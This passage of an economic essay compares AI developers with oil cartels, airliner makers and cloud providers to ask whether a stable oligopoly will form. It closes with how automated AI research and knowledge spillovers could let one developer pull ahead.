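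The oil majors' profits survived better than their market power. The five American companies earned $3.8 billion in 1972 and $9.1 billion in 1982. After inflation, their profits barely rose, but they had lost most of their foreign oil in between. Higher prices made oil from places such as Alaska very profitable, and the companies still owned most of the refineries and sales networks.

MERIP also compares oil with nickel, where about four companies had more than 75% of the world market. In the recession of the early 1980s, the price of nickel fell by more than half, whereas OPEC's members negotiated a cut of about 15%, from $34 to $29 a barrel. The two markets differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that four sellers may not be able to keep prices steady when demand falls.

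### Which lessons from oil apply to AI?

An oilfield cannot be copied or moved, so the company that held the concession could keep out a more skilful rival, and the host government could take the field back. AI developers don't control a natural resource in this way. Their scarcest physical inputs are chips, electricity and data centres, which most of them buy or rent from other companies. A government can seize a data centre, but the trained model inside may already be running elsewhere. The government can still stop the developer from selling the model, as the US government did to Anthropic for 18 days in 2026.

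Holding back supply also costs a company more in AI than in oil. Oil left in the ground is still there next year, so a producer that cuts output mostly postpones its sales. Unused computing time can't be sold later, and a model held back for a year may be nearly worthless by the time it goes on sale. This is another reason to doubt that an "AI OPEC" would last, even if the law allowed one.

Of everything in the oil precedent, shared ownership could most easily recur. Google already owns part of Anthropic. If several leading developers together owned the company that supplied their computing, and it charged them above cost, each would find it less profitable to expand or cut prices, just as Aramco's owners did. Such a venture could have a respectable purpose, such as paying for data centres too expensive for any one developer. Regulators looking for promises about prices might miss it. Stoner's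 proposed defence is a low-cost supplier that sells to outsiders, and in AI the companies that host open-weight models already do this.

### One airliner too many

Aircraft makers had little chance to form cartels, and their rivalry was far more destructive. In 1966 American Airlines asked for a wide-body plane smaller than Boeing's planned 747. Two other U.S. companies, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, proposed similar three-engine designs, the L-1011 and the DC-10. American chose the DC-10 in February 1968. Lockheed cut its price and won orders from TWA and Eastern the next month, and United then chose the DC-10. Both makers now had enough customers to go ahead, though the market probably had room for only one.

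A maker has to pay for the design, the tools and the test flights before it delivers anything, and almost none of that money can be recovered if the plane fails. Building the planes is also very expensive at first. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed for an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. As a formula, if the first plane takes *h* hours of work, the *n*th takes

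*h* × *n*^(−0.32).

If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth takes 64,000 and the 250th takes about 17,000. A maker that has built half as many planes as its rival needs 25% more labour for the next one. A maker that wins more orders early therefore builds its later planes at lower cost, and splitting a market between two similar planes makes both more expensive to build.

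Lockheed built 250 L-1011s, and McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including a tanker version for the US Air Force. At Wright's rate, a single company that built all 696 would have needed 28% less labour for its last plane than Lockheed did for its last. The actual gap was probably larger. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* used L-1011 production data and found that Lockheed also lost experience. When orders fell and workers left, planes became more expensive to build again.

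Rolls-Royce, which made the L-1011's engines, went bankrupt in 1971, and Lockheed needed $250 million in government loan guarantees to continue. For almost all of its 14 years in production, the plane sold for less than the cost of building one more. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on it, not counting development costs. Selling early planes at a loss can make sense if large orders follow, because each plane built makes later ones cheaper to build. Lockheed never got those orders, and in December 1981 it announced that it would stop making airliners.

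McDonnell Douglas outlasted Lockheed but never recovered its old position. It kept updating existing designs while Boeing and Airbus offered families of newer ones. By the time Boeing agreed to buy it in 1996, McDonnell Douglas had about 6% of the market for large airliners, compared with 64% for Boeing and 30% for Airbus, according to the European Commission. The purchase raised the concentration index from 5,032 to 5,800. American regulators allowed it because they judged that McDonnell Douglas was no longer an effective competitor. The Commission approved it only after Boeing promised not to enforce contracts that made it the sole supplier to three American airlines for 20 years.

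The Lockheed case shows that the number of competitors can be a misleading sign of balance. For years the industry had more wide-body makers than it could support, which made competition look healthy. An AI developer with patient investors could likewise keep selling at a loss long after it had lost any realistic prospect of earning back its costs.

### How a subsidy can keep a rival out

Airbus began in 1970 as a joint project of European companies with government support. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) uses Airbus to explain a theory by the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer. In the example, Boeing and Airbus could each build a 150-seat plane and sell it only abroad, but the market is profitable for just one maker.

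| Who builds the plane? | Profits without a subsidy | Profits if Airbus gets 10 for building |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing −5, Airbus 5 |
| Only Boeing | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Only Airbus | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 |

Without a subsidy, the company that commits first gets the market. If Boeing has a head start, it builds, and Airbus stays out because it would lose 5. If Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 before Boeing commits, Airbus will build because it makes money whatever Boeing does. Boeing would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out. The subsidy of 10 raises Airbus's profit from 0 to 110, and 100 of that is profit Boeing would otherwise have earned.

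The contest between the L-1011 and the DC-10 matched the first row of the table, as both companies built and both lost. Neither had a big enough head start to keep the other out. The example therefore depends on one side being able to commit first and on everyone knowing the payoffs.

Small changes in those payoffs can reverse the conclusion. If Boeing's costs are lower, so that it earns 5 even when both companies build, it will build no matter what Europe does. If Europe then pays Airbus 10 to build, Airbus earns 5, and Europe is 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. Washington could also retaliate. If it pays Boeing 10 in the original example, both companies build and report profits of 5, but each side has paid 10 to get them.

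Krugman raised several of these objections himself and concluded that free trade was still a sensible rule of thumb. His point about entry applies directly to AI. If a market has room for four or five firms, new entry removes most of the excess profit, and a subsidy mainly gives foreign customers lower prices. He also cited a finding by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman that with two firms the best policy can change from a subsidy to a tax when they compete on price instead of quantity, and AI developers do some of both. A government that pays for a national AI developer to capture profits therefore has a weaker argument than Airbus's backers had. It would have a better case if it wanted a secure supply.

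### Launch aid and the truce

European governments supported Airbus mainly with launch aid, loans towards the cost of developing a plane. Airbus repays them through a charge on each plane it sells, so the governments bear part of the loss if the plane sells badly. This removes much of the risk that ruined Lockheed. Germany also protected its part of Airbus against a weak dollar. Gernot Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, expected this guarantee to cost about 240 million marks in 1990.

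Unlike in Krugman's example, Boeing stayed in the market, and the American and European governments argued over subsidies. A 1992 agreement allowed limited subsidies, but in 2004 the United States abandoned it and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Europe then complained about American support for Boeing, including tax breaks and research contracts. The WTO found illegal subsidies on both sides and allowed both to retaliate with tariffs. In 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs, which covered about $11.5 billion of goods.

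They extended the truce in July 2026. In October, the US trade representative warned that a $3.4 billion loan to Airbus from the European Investment Bank might violate it (Rogelberg, 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). Boeing had asked Washington in July to look into the loan. Airbus still borrows from a public lender after more than 50 years and thousands of sales.

Public support gave airlines a second supplier. Without it, the mergers and failures in the United States might have left Boeing as the only one. Governments that want a second or third AI developer could copy launch aid by paying part of the cost of training a model in return for a share of its sales. The developer would have only months to earn the money back, though, while a successful airliner sells for decades. The legal risk would also differ, because the WTO's subsidy rules cover goods, and access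 to an AI model is usually a service.

### COMAC and the barrier of certification

China is trying to add a third large aircraft maker. State-owned COMAC builds the C919, which competes with the smaller Airbus and Boeing jets and has carried passengers in China since 2023. To sell it widely, COMAC needs approval from foreign safety regulators, above all the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, European pilots had almost finished their test flights by July 2026 and had found no major hardware risks, but nobody could say when the agency would approve the jet.

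COMAC has made more progress with a smaller jet, the C909. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) counts nine of them with airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, and reports an agreement with Air Cambodia for 20 more. Chinese airlines also fly COMAC's planes abroad, and by November the two models had reached 12 countries outside mainland China. Airlines in the Gulf still placed their big orders with Airbus and Boeing. Approval from neighbouring countries can open a regional market, but it has not yet made COMAC a threat to the leaders elsewhere.

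China has some influence over the process because it buys so many planes. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that late deliveries of Airbus jets in China were linked to Europe's slow approval of the C919. The United States also has influence, since an American-French joint venture makes the C919's engines. Washington suspended exports of those engines for several weeks in 2025, much as it restricts the chips that Chinese AI developers need.

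Chinese AI developers have had a far easier time abroad. Anyone can download Kimi or DeepSeek without waiting for a regulator, and a business can try one on a small task the same day. An airline adopting a new plane needs certified aircraft, trained pilots and a supply of spare parts for 20 years or more. If governments required safety tests before the release of every advanced AI model, the market would become more like aviation. Established developers would be better protected, and a regulator could delay a foreign model for political reasons while describing the delay as caution.

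Slow product cycles also make aircraft a more stable business than AI. After two crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019. Airbus could not take most of Boeing's customers because its factories were already booked for years. Boeing survived a failure that might have finished a company in a market with spare capacity. In AI, by contrast, customers on OpenRouter moved a large share of their spending to Google within two weeks of a new model's release. An AI developer can lose its position much faster than Boeing, but it can also recover faster, since its next model may be only months away.

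The biggest difference between aircraft and AI models is how easily they can be copied. Even with a complete set of drawings, a new aircraft maker would need factories, suppliers and experience to build the plane, and then a certificate to sell it. A second copy of an AI model costs almost nothing to make, and a rival may be able to reproduce much of the model's ability through distillation. AI therefore has only a weak counterpart to the learning curve that hurt Lockheed. Developers learn to train and run models more efficiently, but followers can pick up some of that knowledge from published research and former employees. The main risk in the aircraft industry has been that high costs would drive out a competitor, and AI developers face similar costs with less protection from imitators.

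## How good a precedent is cloud computing?

Amodei based his forecast of "three, maybe four" developers on cloud computing, in which companies rent out processing, storage and software tools from large data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead that market. Unlike oil companies and aircraft makers, they supply much of AI developers' computing, own parts of Anthropic and OpenAI, and sell AI models of their own.

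### Three leaders and a long tail

Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to data from the research firm Synergy reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The earlier market shares below also come from Synergy, as reported in Mission Critical Magazine's *AWS remains dominant despite Microsoft and Google growth surges*, ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* and Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

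| Share of world spending | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 31% | 9% | 4% |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% |

The three firms' combined share rose from 44% in 2015 to 63% in 2021 and has hardly moved since, although the market is now almost four times as large. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* mentions a change in how Synergy treats Microsoft, so comparisons over a decade are rough. The share also depends on how the market is defined, and in 2021 the three had 70% of the narrower public cloud market. A narrower definition may also explain the OECD's higher figure of 74% for 2023.

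Google is now third, but in 2015 it was behind IBM, which had 7% of the market then and has about 1% now. AWS has led throughout. Its share is shrinking, but this has done it little harm so far, since its sales grew by 39% in the latest year.

The worldwide cloud market is less concentrated than the market for AI models. Synergy's market shares give the cloud a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,350, equivalent to seven firms of equal size, while Menlo's figures for model access are equivalent to two and a half. AI has also brought newcomers into the cloud business. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, has 3% of the market, Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave have 2% each, and OpenAI has about 1%. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

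China has its own leading cloud providers. Alibaba receives 4% of world cloud spending, and Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and three state telecom companies receive about 1% each. Within China, the research firm Canalys estimated that Alibaba had 33% of the market in early 2025, Huawei 18% and Tencent 10%. AWS and Azure operate there only through local partners. The cloud market thus has two groups of about three leaders, like the earlier example of a world market split into closed halves.

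The leading cloud businesses are far more profitable than any AI developer has shown itself to be. In the third quarter of 2025, AWS kept about 35% of its revenue as operating profit and Google Cloud 24%. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit, but the division that includes Azure kept 43%. Anthropic kept 8% in its best quarter of 2026.

Google's cloud business lost $5.6 billion in 2020 on revenue of $13.1 billion and didn't make a quarterly profit until 2023. Google could afford to wait because search advertising paid for the losses, and Amazon and Microsoft had other large businesses too. The cloud precedent is therefore more encouraging for Google's AI models than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on investors to cover their losses.

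### Why cloud customers stay

*Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is the most detailed study of how these firms keep their position. It concluded that competition was not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. In Britain and the European Economic Area, AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure, and Google had 5% to 10%. AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

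The cloud market is expensive to enter. Data centres, networks and servers are largely sunk costs, and bigger providers have lower average costs. Customers also want a wide range of services from one supplier, so a newcomer can't start with just a few.

Customers also rarely switch providers. Fewer than 1% do so in a year. Large customers often use more than one cloud but spend most of their money with one. The CMA examined several possible reasons.

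Egress fees are charges for moving data out of a cloud. At AWS's long-standing American list prices of 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, moving out a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs about $54,000, roughly as much as keeping it in ordinary storage for two and a half months. Moving data in is free. The CMA called these fees a key commercial barrier, especially for small customers and those with a lot of data. But the fees can't be the whole explanation, because all three leading providers said in early 2024 that they would waive them for customers who left completely, and no surge of departures followed.

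The work of switching probably matters more. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer has to rewrite software and retrain staff before it can move. Many customers told the CMA that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

Committed-spending agreements give customers a discount if they promise to spend a minimum amount. In theory, these agreements can shut out rivals. Suppose a customer gets 10% off for committing to buy $10 million of services a year, so it pays $9 million. If it moves a fifth of its work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays $8 million for the rest. The rival can then charge at most $1 million for work with a list price of $2 million, and would lose money if its costs were two-thirds of the list price. Real agreements seem to be milder. The CMA found that they were widespread and influenced where customers placed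 their work, but it did not count them as harmful because rivals could still compete against them profitably.

The CMA did object to how Microsoft licenses software such as Windows Server and SQL Server, its database program. AWS and Google have to buy licences from Microsoft to offer these products on their own clouds, and the wholesale price can be higher than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. They can't get some products at all. The CMA found evidence consistent with partial foreclosure, meaning that Microsoft had made its rivals less competitive without driving them out.

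### What regulators have done since

The 2025 decision recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on each company. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary changes to their cloud businesses. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies promised British customers 180 days of free data transfers when they switch providers, even if they move only one service. They also agreed to cut fees for customers who use several clouds and to build direct connections to rivals' data centres. The board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so it opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software in May.

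By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and connected their data centres to Google's, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and move software across clouds, and had not ruled out a full cloud investigation. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, including Windows and Office. One question is whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

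The European Union has gone further with its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025 and gives customers a right to switch providers. A provider can demand at most two months' notice and normally has to complete the move within 30 days. It can charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it can charge nothing. Customers who use two clouds side by side may still have to pay for transfers between them, but only at cost.

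On 8 December 2026 the European Commission also made AWS and Azure the first cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission cites their nearly two decades of leadership and the difficulty of switching, and adds that their investments in AI reinforce both. The companies have six months to comply. They will have to let customers transfer data continuously and in real time or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. But few of the law's other rules suit cloud services, and the Commission is still studying whether the law is the right tool for them.

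### Where the comparison breaks down

Cloud computing is a good precedent for the number of firms. It shows that an industry with enormous sunk costs can have about three leaders for many years, even while it grows quickly, and that the leaders can make money without driving one another out.

Cloud computing is a much weaker precedent for profits. Cloud companies have both high entry costs and customers who rarely leave, while AI developers have only the high entry costs. On OpenRouter, Google's share among the closed-model sellers rose by 15 points in two weeks of November, whereas its share of the cloud market took 11 years to rise by 12 points. OpenRouter's users switch unusually readily, but many businesses in Ramp's broader data also pay more than one developer.

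Switching clouds is harder than switching models because a cloud stores years of a customer's data and runs software written for that cloud. A model used through an API mostly takes in text and returns text, so replacing it can be as simple as changing a few settings and checking the results. Cloud providers make this even easier by offering models from several developers through one account.

The CMA's findings suggest that Amodei was comparing two kinds of difference when he told Patel that models differ more than clouds do. Clouds may perform similar tasks equally well, but their incompatible interfaces make it hard for customers to leave, and AWS has stayed in first place for over a decade. Any advantage in quality keeps a model's customers only until a better model comes out, and the lead among models has changed hands within months.

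The comparison with cloud computing is also weak because AI models are easier to copy. A company that copies a cloud provider's interface still needs data centres to offer the service, whereas a developer that distils a rival's model obtains part of the expensive asset. There are also free Chinese models only a few months behind the leader, and cloud computing has no equivalent.

The two industries may also become more alike. The CMA expects AI coding agents to make it at least somewhat easier to switch clouds. In 2025 it found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud. A year later Google Cloud's revenue had doubled, partly because of strong demand for its AI chips. AI could therefore unsettle the cloud oligopoly before AI developers form a similar one.

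### Suppliers, owners and rivals

Each of the three cloud leaders now supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, have also agreed to invest in both, as has Nvidia. The table lists the main deals announced up to the spring of 2026. Many of the larger sums depend on conditions or cover several years, and later share sales have diluted the percentage stakes.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
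|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of the company (October 2025); $250 billion Azure contract | Up to $5 billion of investment; $30 billion Azure contract (November 2025) |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion of investment (February 2026); AWS contracts worth $138 billion | $8 billion invested by 2024, up to $25 billion more (April 2026); AWS contract for over $100 billion |
| Google | Cloud supplier since 2025 | About 14% of the company (early 2025); up to $40 billion more (April 2026); up to a million Google AI chips |
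| Nvidia | $30 billion of investment (February 2026) | Up to $10 billion of investment (November 2025) |
| Oracle | Cloud contract worth about $300 billion (2025) | No comparable deal |

Some of this money goes in a circle. Nvidia invests in a developer, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips, either directly or through a cloud company. Other chipmakers have made similar deals. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips.

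The suppliers also compete with the developers. Google has Gemini, Amazon has the Nova models, and Microsoft trains its own models and sells Copilot. Direct rivals also do business with each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its own models.

### Would a supplier keep its rivals alive?

These ties could help preserve the balance. A cloud company that sells to several developers doesn't depend on any one of them, whereas a single surviving developer could bargain hard over price. The CMA noted that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, were renting the specialised computing used for AI, so each is hard to replace. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted future revenue, so it would hurt itself badly if it ruined OpenAI.

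But a supplier that also sells models could gain customers by refusing to supply a rival developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $58 on computing for every $100 of revenue. Suppose one cloud company supplied all of that computing and kept 35% of the price, or about $20, as profit. If it stopped supplying Anthropic, it would lose that $20, but some of Anthropic's customers would switch to its own model. If it kept half of their spending as profit, it would need to win more than 40% of Anthropic's customers to come out ahead.

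If Anthropic's customers spread across the other sellers in proportion to current shares, Google would win about a fifth of them by Menlo's figures. It would gain $10, only half of what it lost, and would also lose money on its stake in Anthropic. But if Gemini sold as well as OpenAI's models, Google would win nearly half of the customers and gain about $23. A supplier therefore has less reason to keep a developer in business as its own models improve.

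The argument is even weaker when computing is scarce, because the calculation assumes that the computing Anthropic had used would stand idle. When other customers are waiting, the supplier can rent it to them and lose almost nothing, so foreclosure would be profitable if it won the supplier even a few customers. A glut would make suppliers more eager to keep every developer in business, but would also leave them with less money to invest.

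A supplier can harm a developer without cutting it off. Microsoft's software licences show that charging a rival more can be enough, and a cloud company could also give its own researchers the newest chips first. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for the developers to change supplier and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The CMA reviewed Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, but concluded that it could not investigate any of them as a merger.

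Shared ownership may also soften competition, as it did among the owners of Aramco. Amazon gains less from a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic if it owns part of both. However, minority investors can't set a developer's prices, and the price cuts in 2026 don't suggest that any investor tried to prevent a price war.

So far the developers have become less dependent on any one supplier. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and gave up its remaining right of first refusal that October. OpenAI signed its first contract with AWS within days. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and when it ran short of computing in 2026 it found more, though it was expensive. A single hostile supplier could make either developer less profitable but would struggle to shut it down.

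Nvidia is a partial exception, because many of its customers have few good alternatives to its chips. But it has the least to gain from foreclosure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design chips to replace Nvidia's, so it benefits from having many other buyers, and it has invested in xAI and CoreWeave as well as in OpenAI and Anthropic. If any supplier came to profit from weakening Anthropic, it would probably be Google, because it works in every layer from chips to models.

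## Could automated AI research let one developer pull away?

Even without foreclosure, the balance could collapse if one developer's research advances faster than everyone else's. AI models already write much of the code that goes into their successors. If better models speed up research, the developer with the best ones improves fastest, and a small lead can grow until no rival can close it. Cloud companies have no comparable advantage, since having a better data centre doesn't speed up the design of the next one.

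### How a small lead might become decisive

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would design better machines, which would design better ones still. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what this would mean for rival projects, and used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world. Whether the front-runner gets such a lead depends on how far behind the next project is and how long the explosion lasts. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-week explosion before the runner-up began, but if the explosion took twenty years, several projects would go through it at the same time.

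Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the argument its modern form in 2025, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They ask whether progress would accelerate once AI systems could do all the work of AI research, even if the supply of chips stayed the same. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

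If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so it takes the same time. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | 49 years |
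| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 14 months |

Eth and Davidson conclude from past research that *r* could well be above 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The range for *r* includes both an explosion and a gradual slowdown. The estimates of *r* also come from decades in which people did the research and had more computing power every year, so they may not apply to AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips.

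Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, add two slower feedback loops, one through better chip technology and one through more chip production. These would help any one developer less than software improvements would, because chipmakers sell to several developers, while a developer can keep its software improvements to itself.

An intelligence explosion would not automatically produce a monopoly. Suppose two developers have the same computing power and make the same discoveries, but one is six months behind. However fast progress becomes, the follower reaches each level of ability six months after the leader. But the difference in their abilities at any given moment grows as progress speeds up. If research becomes ten times faster, a six-month lag equals five years of progress at the old pace, and the follower may have nothing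 that customers want.

### When does a gap grow?

A simple equation shows what the argument needs. Let *G* be the gap between the leader and a follower, measured in years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. As an illustration, suppose the gap changes at the yearly rate

(φ − *d*)*G*.

φ measures how strongly a lead causes itself to grow. If φ is 0.4, a developer that is one year ahead gains another 0.4 years of progress on its rival annually. *d* measures how fast knowledge spreads. If *d* is 1 and φ is 0, half of any gap disappears in about eight months. The table starts with a gap of six months.

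| φ | *d* | What happens to the gap | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | Halves in 14 months | 1 month |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | Doubles in 17 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | Halves in 17 months | 1 month |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Doubles in 42 months | 11 months |

Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader won't pull away as long as knowledge spreads to its rivals quickly enough. But if the leader can keep its methods secret, a small speedup is enough for it to pull away slowly.

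The leader may also have an advantage that doesn't depend on its lead, such as a bigger budget. If this advantage adds three months to the gap every year, the gap settles at three months divided by (*d* − φ). If *d* is 1, the gap settles at 5 months when φ is 0.4, 15 months when φ is 0.8 and 30 months when φ is 0.9. One developer could therefore end up far ahead of the rest even if φ never exceeds *d*.

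### How strong is the feedback?

Google's own accounts of automated AI research differ. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. About seven weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

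These statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug models. Such help can matter a great deal before it registers in a measure of overall progress. The incentives also differ, since a safety report that found a large acceleration would raise awkward questions about safeguards, whereas an executive explaining a run of fast releases has reason to stress how advanced the lab's methods are. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements, but it covers the period before most of the Gemini 4 models came out.

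Anthropic has gone furthest in making automated research part of its plans. Its paper *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for the stage at which AI agents build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz reads the company's stock market filing as making this the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that on 2 November the company added that future models may imminently meet its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", though it had not placed any current model above that threshold. Such filings must disclose risks, so "may imminently" is partly legal caution. The warning about losing to rivals is more revealing, because it implies that Anthropic expects them to try to close the loop too.

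The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

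METR's figures allow a crude estimate of φ. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace each year. That contribution built up while the models advanced by about two years' worth, so φ is 0.8 divided by 2, or 0.4. METR's lower and upper figures give about 0.2 and 0.5. The calculation assumes that AI contributed almost nothing a year earlier and that its contribution rose steadily. If most of the rise came in the last few months, φ is now higher, and it could keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

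Even the doubling is uncertain, since Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's findings that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this extrapolation naive. It requires the feedback to become much stronger than it is now.

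Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, yet METR's central estimate is that the company's models improve only twice as fast. The two figures use different baselines, but much of the extra code evidently does not improve the models.

OpenAI's records give a similar impression. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained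 models.

Tests of original research are less encouraging still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public speed records for training small models. AI contributed to some of the record-setting entries, but the records were not falling noticeably faster than before.

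The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks popular forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) starts from a benchmark-based estimate that AI can complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and compares it with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Such agents can still save a researcher a lot of time, but someone has to check their work often. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so his comparison can't rule out that Anthropic is ahead in automating research.

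Published test scores provide a rough check. If Anthropic had progressed twice as fast as Google for a year, it should have gained about a year's worth of Google's progress on Google. Instead, Google had almost caught up on Artificial Analysis's index by November. Either Google's research had sped up too, or Google could draw on enough of what others had learned to keep up, or Anthropic's lead was in models that outsiders could not test.

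### What leaks and what stays secret

Nobody has measured *d* directly. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and Turing Post reports that Google lost key scientists in 2026 while it was moving others to work on agents. Published papers also spread ideas. A rival can learn from a released model's answers, or see that something is possible and look for its own way to do it. Open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months, which suggests that these channels work well.

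Once a leading developer releases a coding agent, rivals may be able to use it in their own research, so the leader's research advantage comes only from tools its rivals can't use. The leader can forbid competitors to use the agent or cut off their access, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025, but a rival with a comparable agent loses little. Automated research therefore does most to widen a lead when the leader keeps its strongest models to itself.

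Anthropic already treats research methods as secrets. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy at least some of what makes its research faster. It is reassuring that this knowledge could spread, but that also gives every leader a reason to publish less. Some of the ways developers have learned from each other may therefore narrow just as AI does more to speed up AI research.

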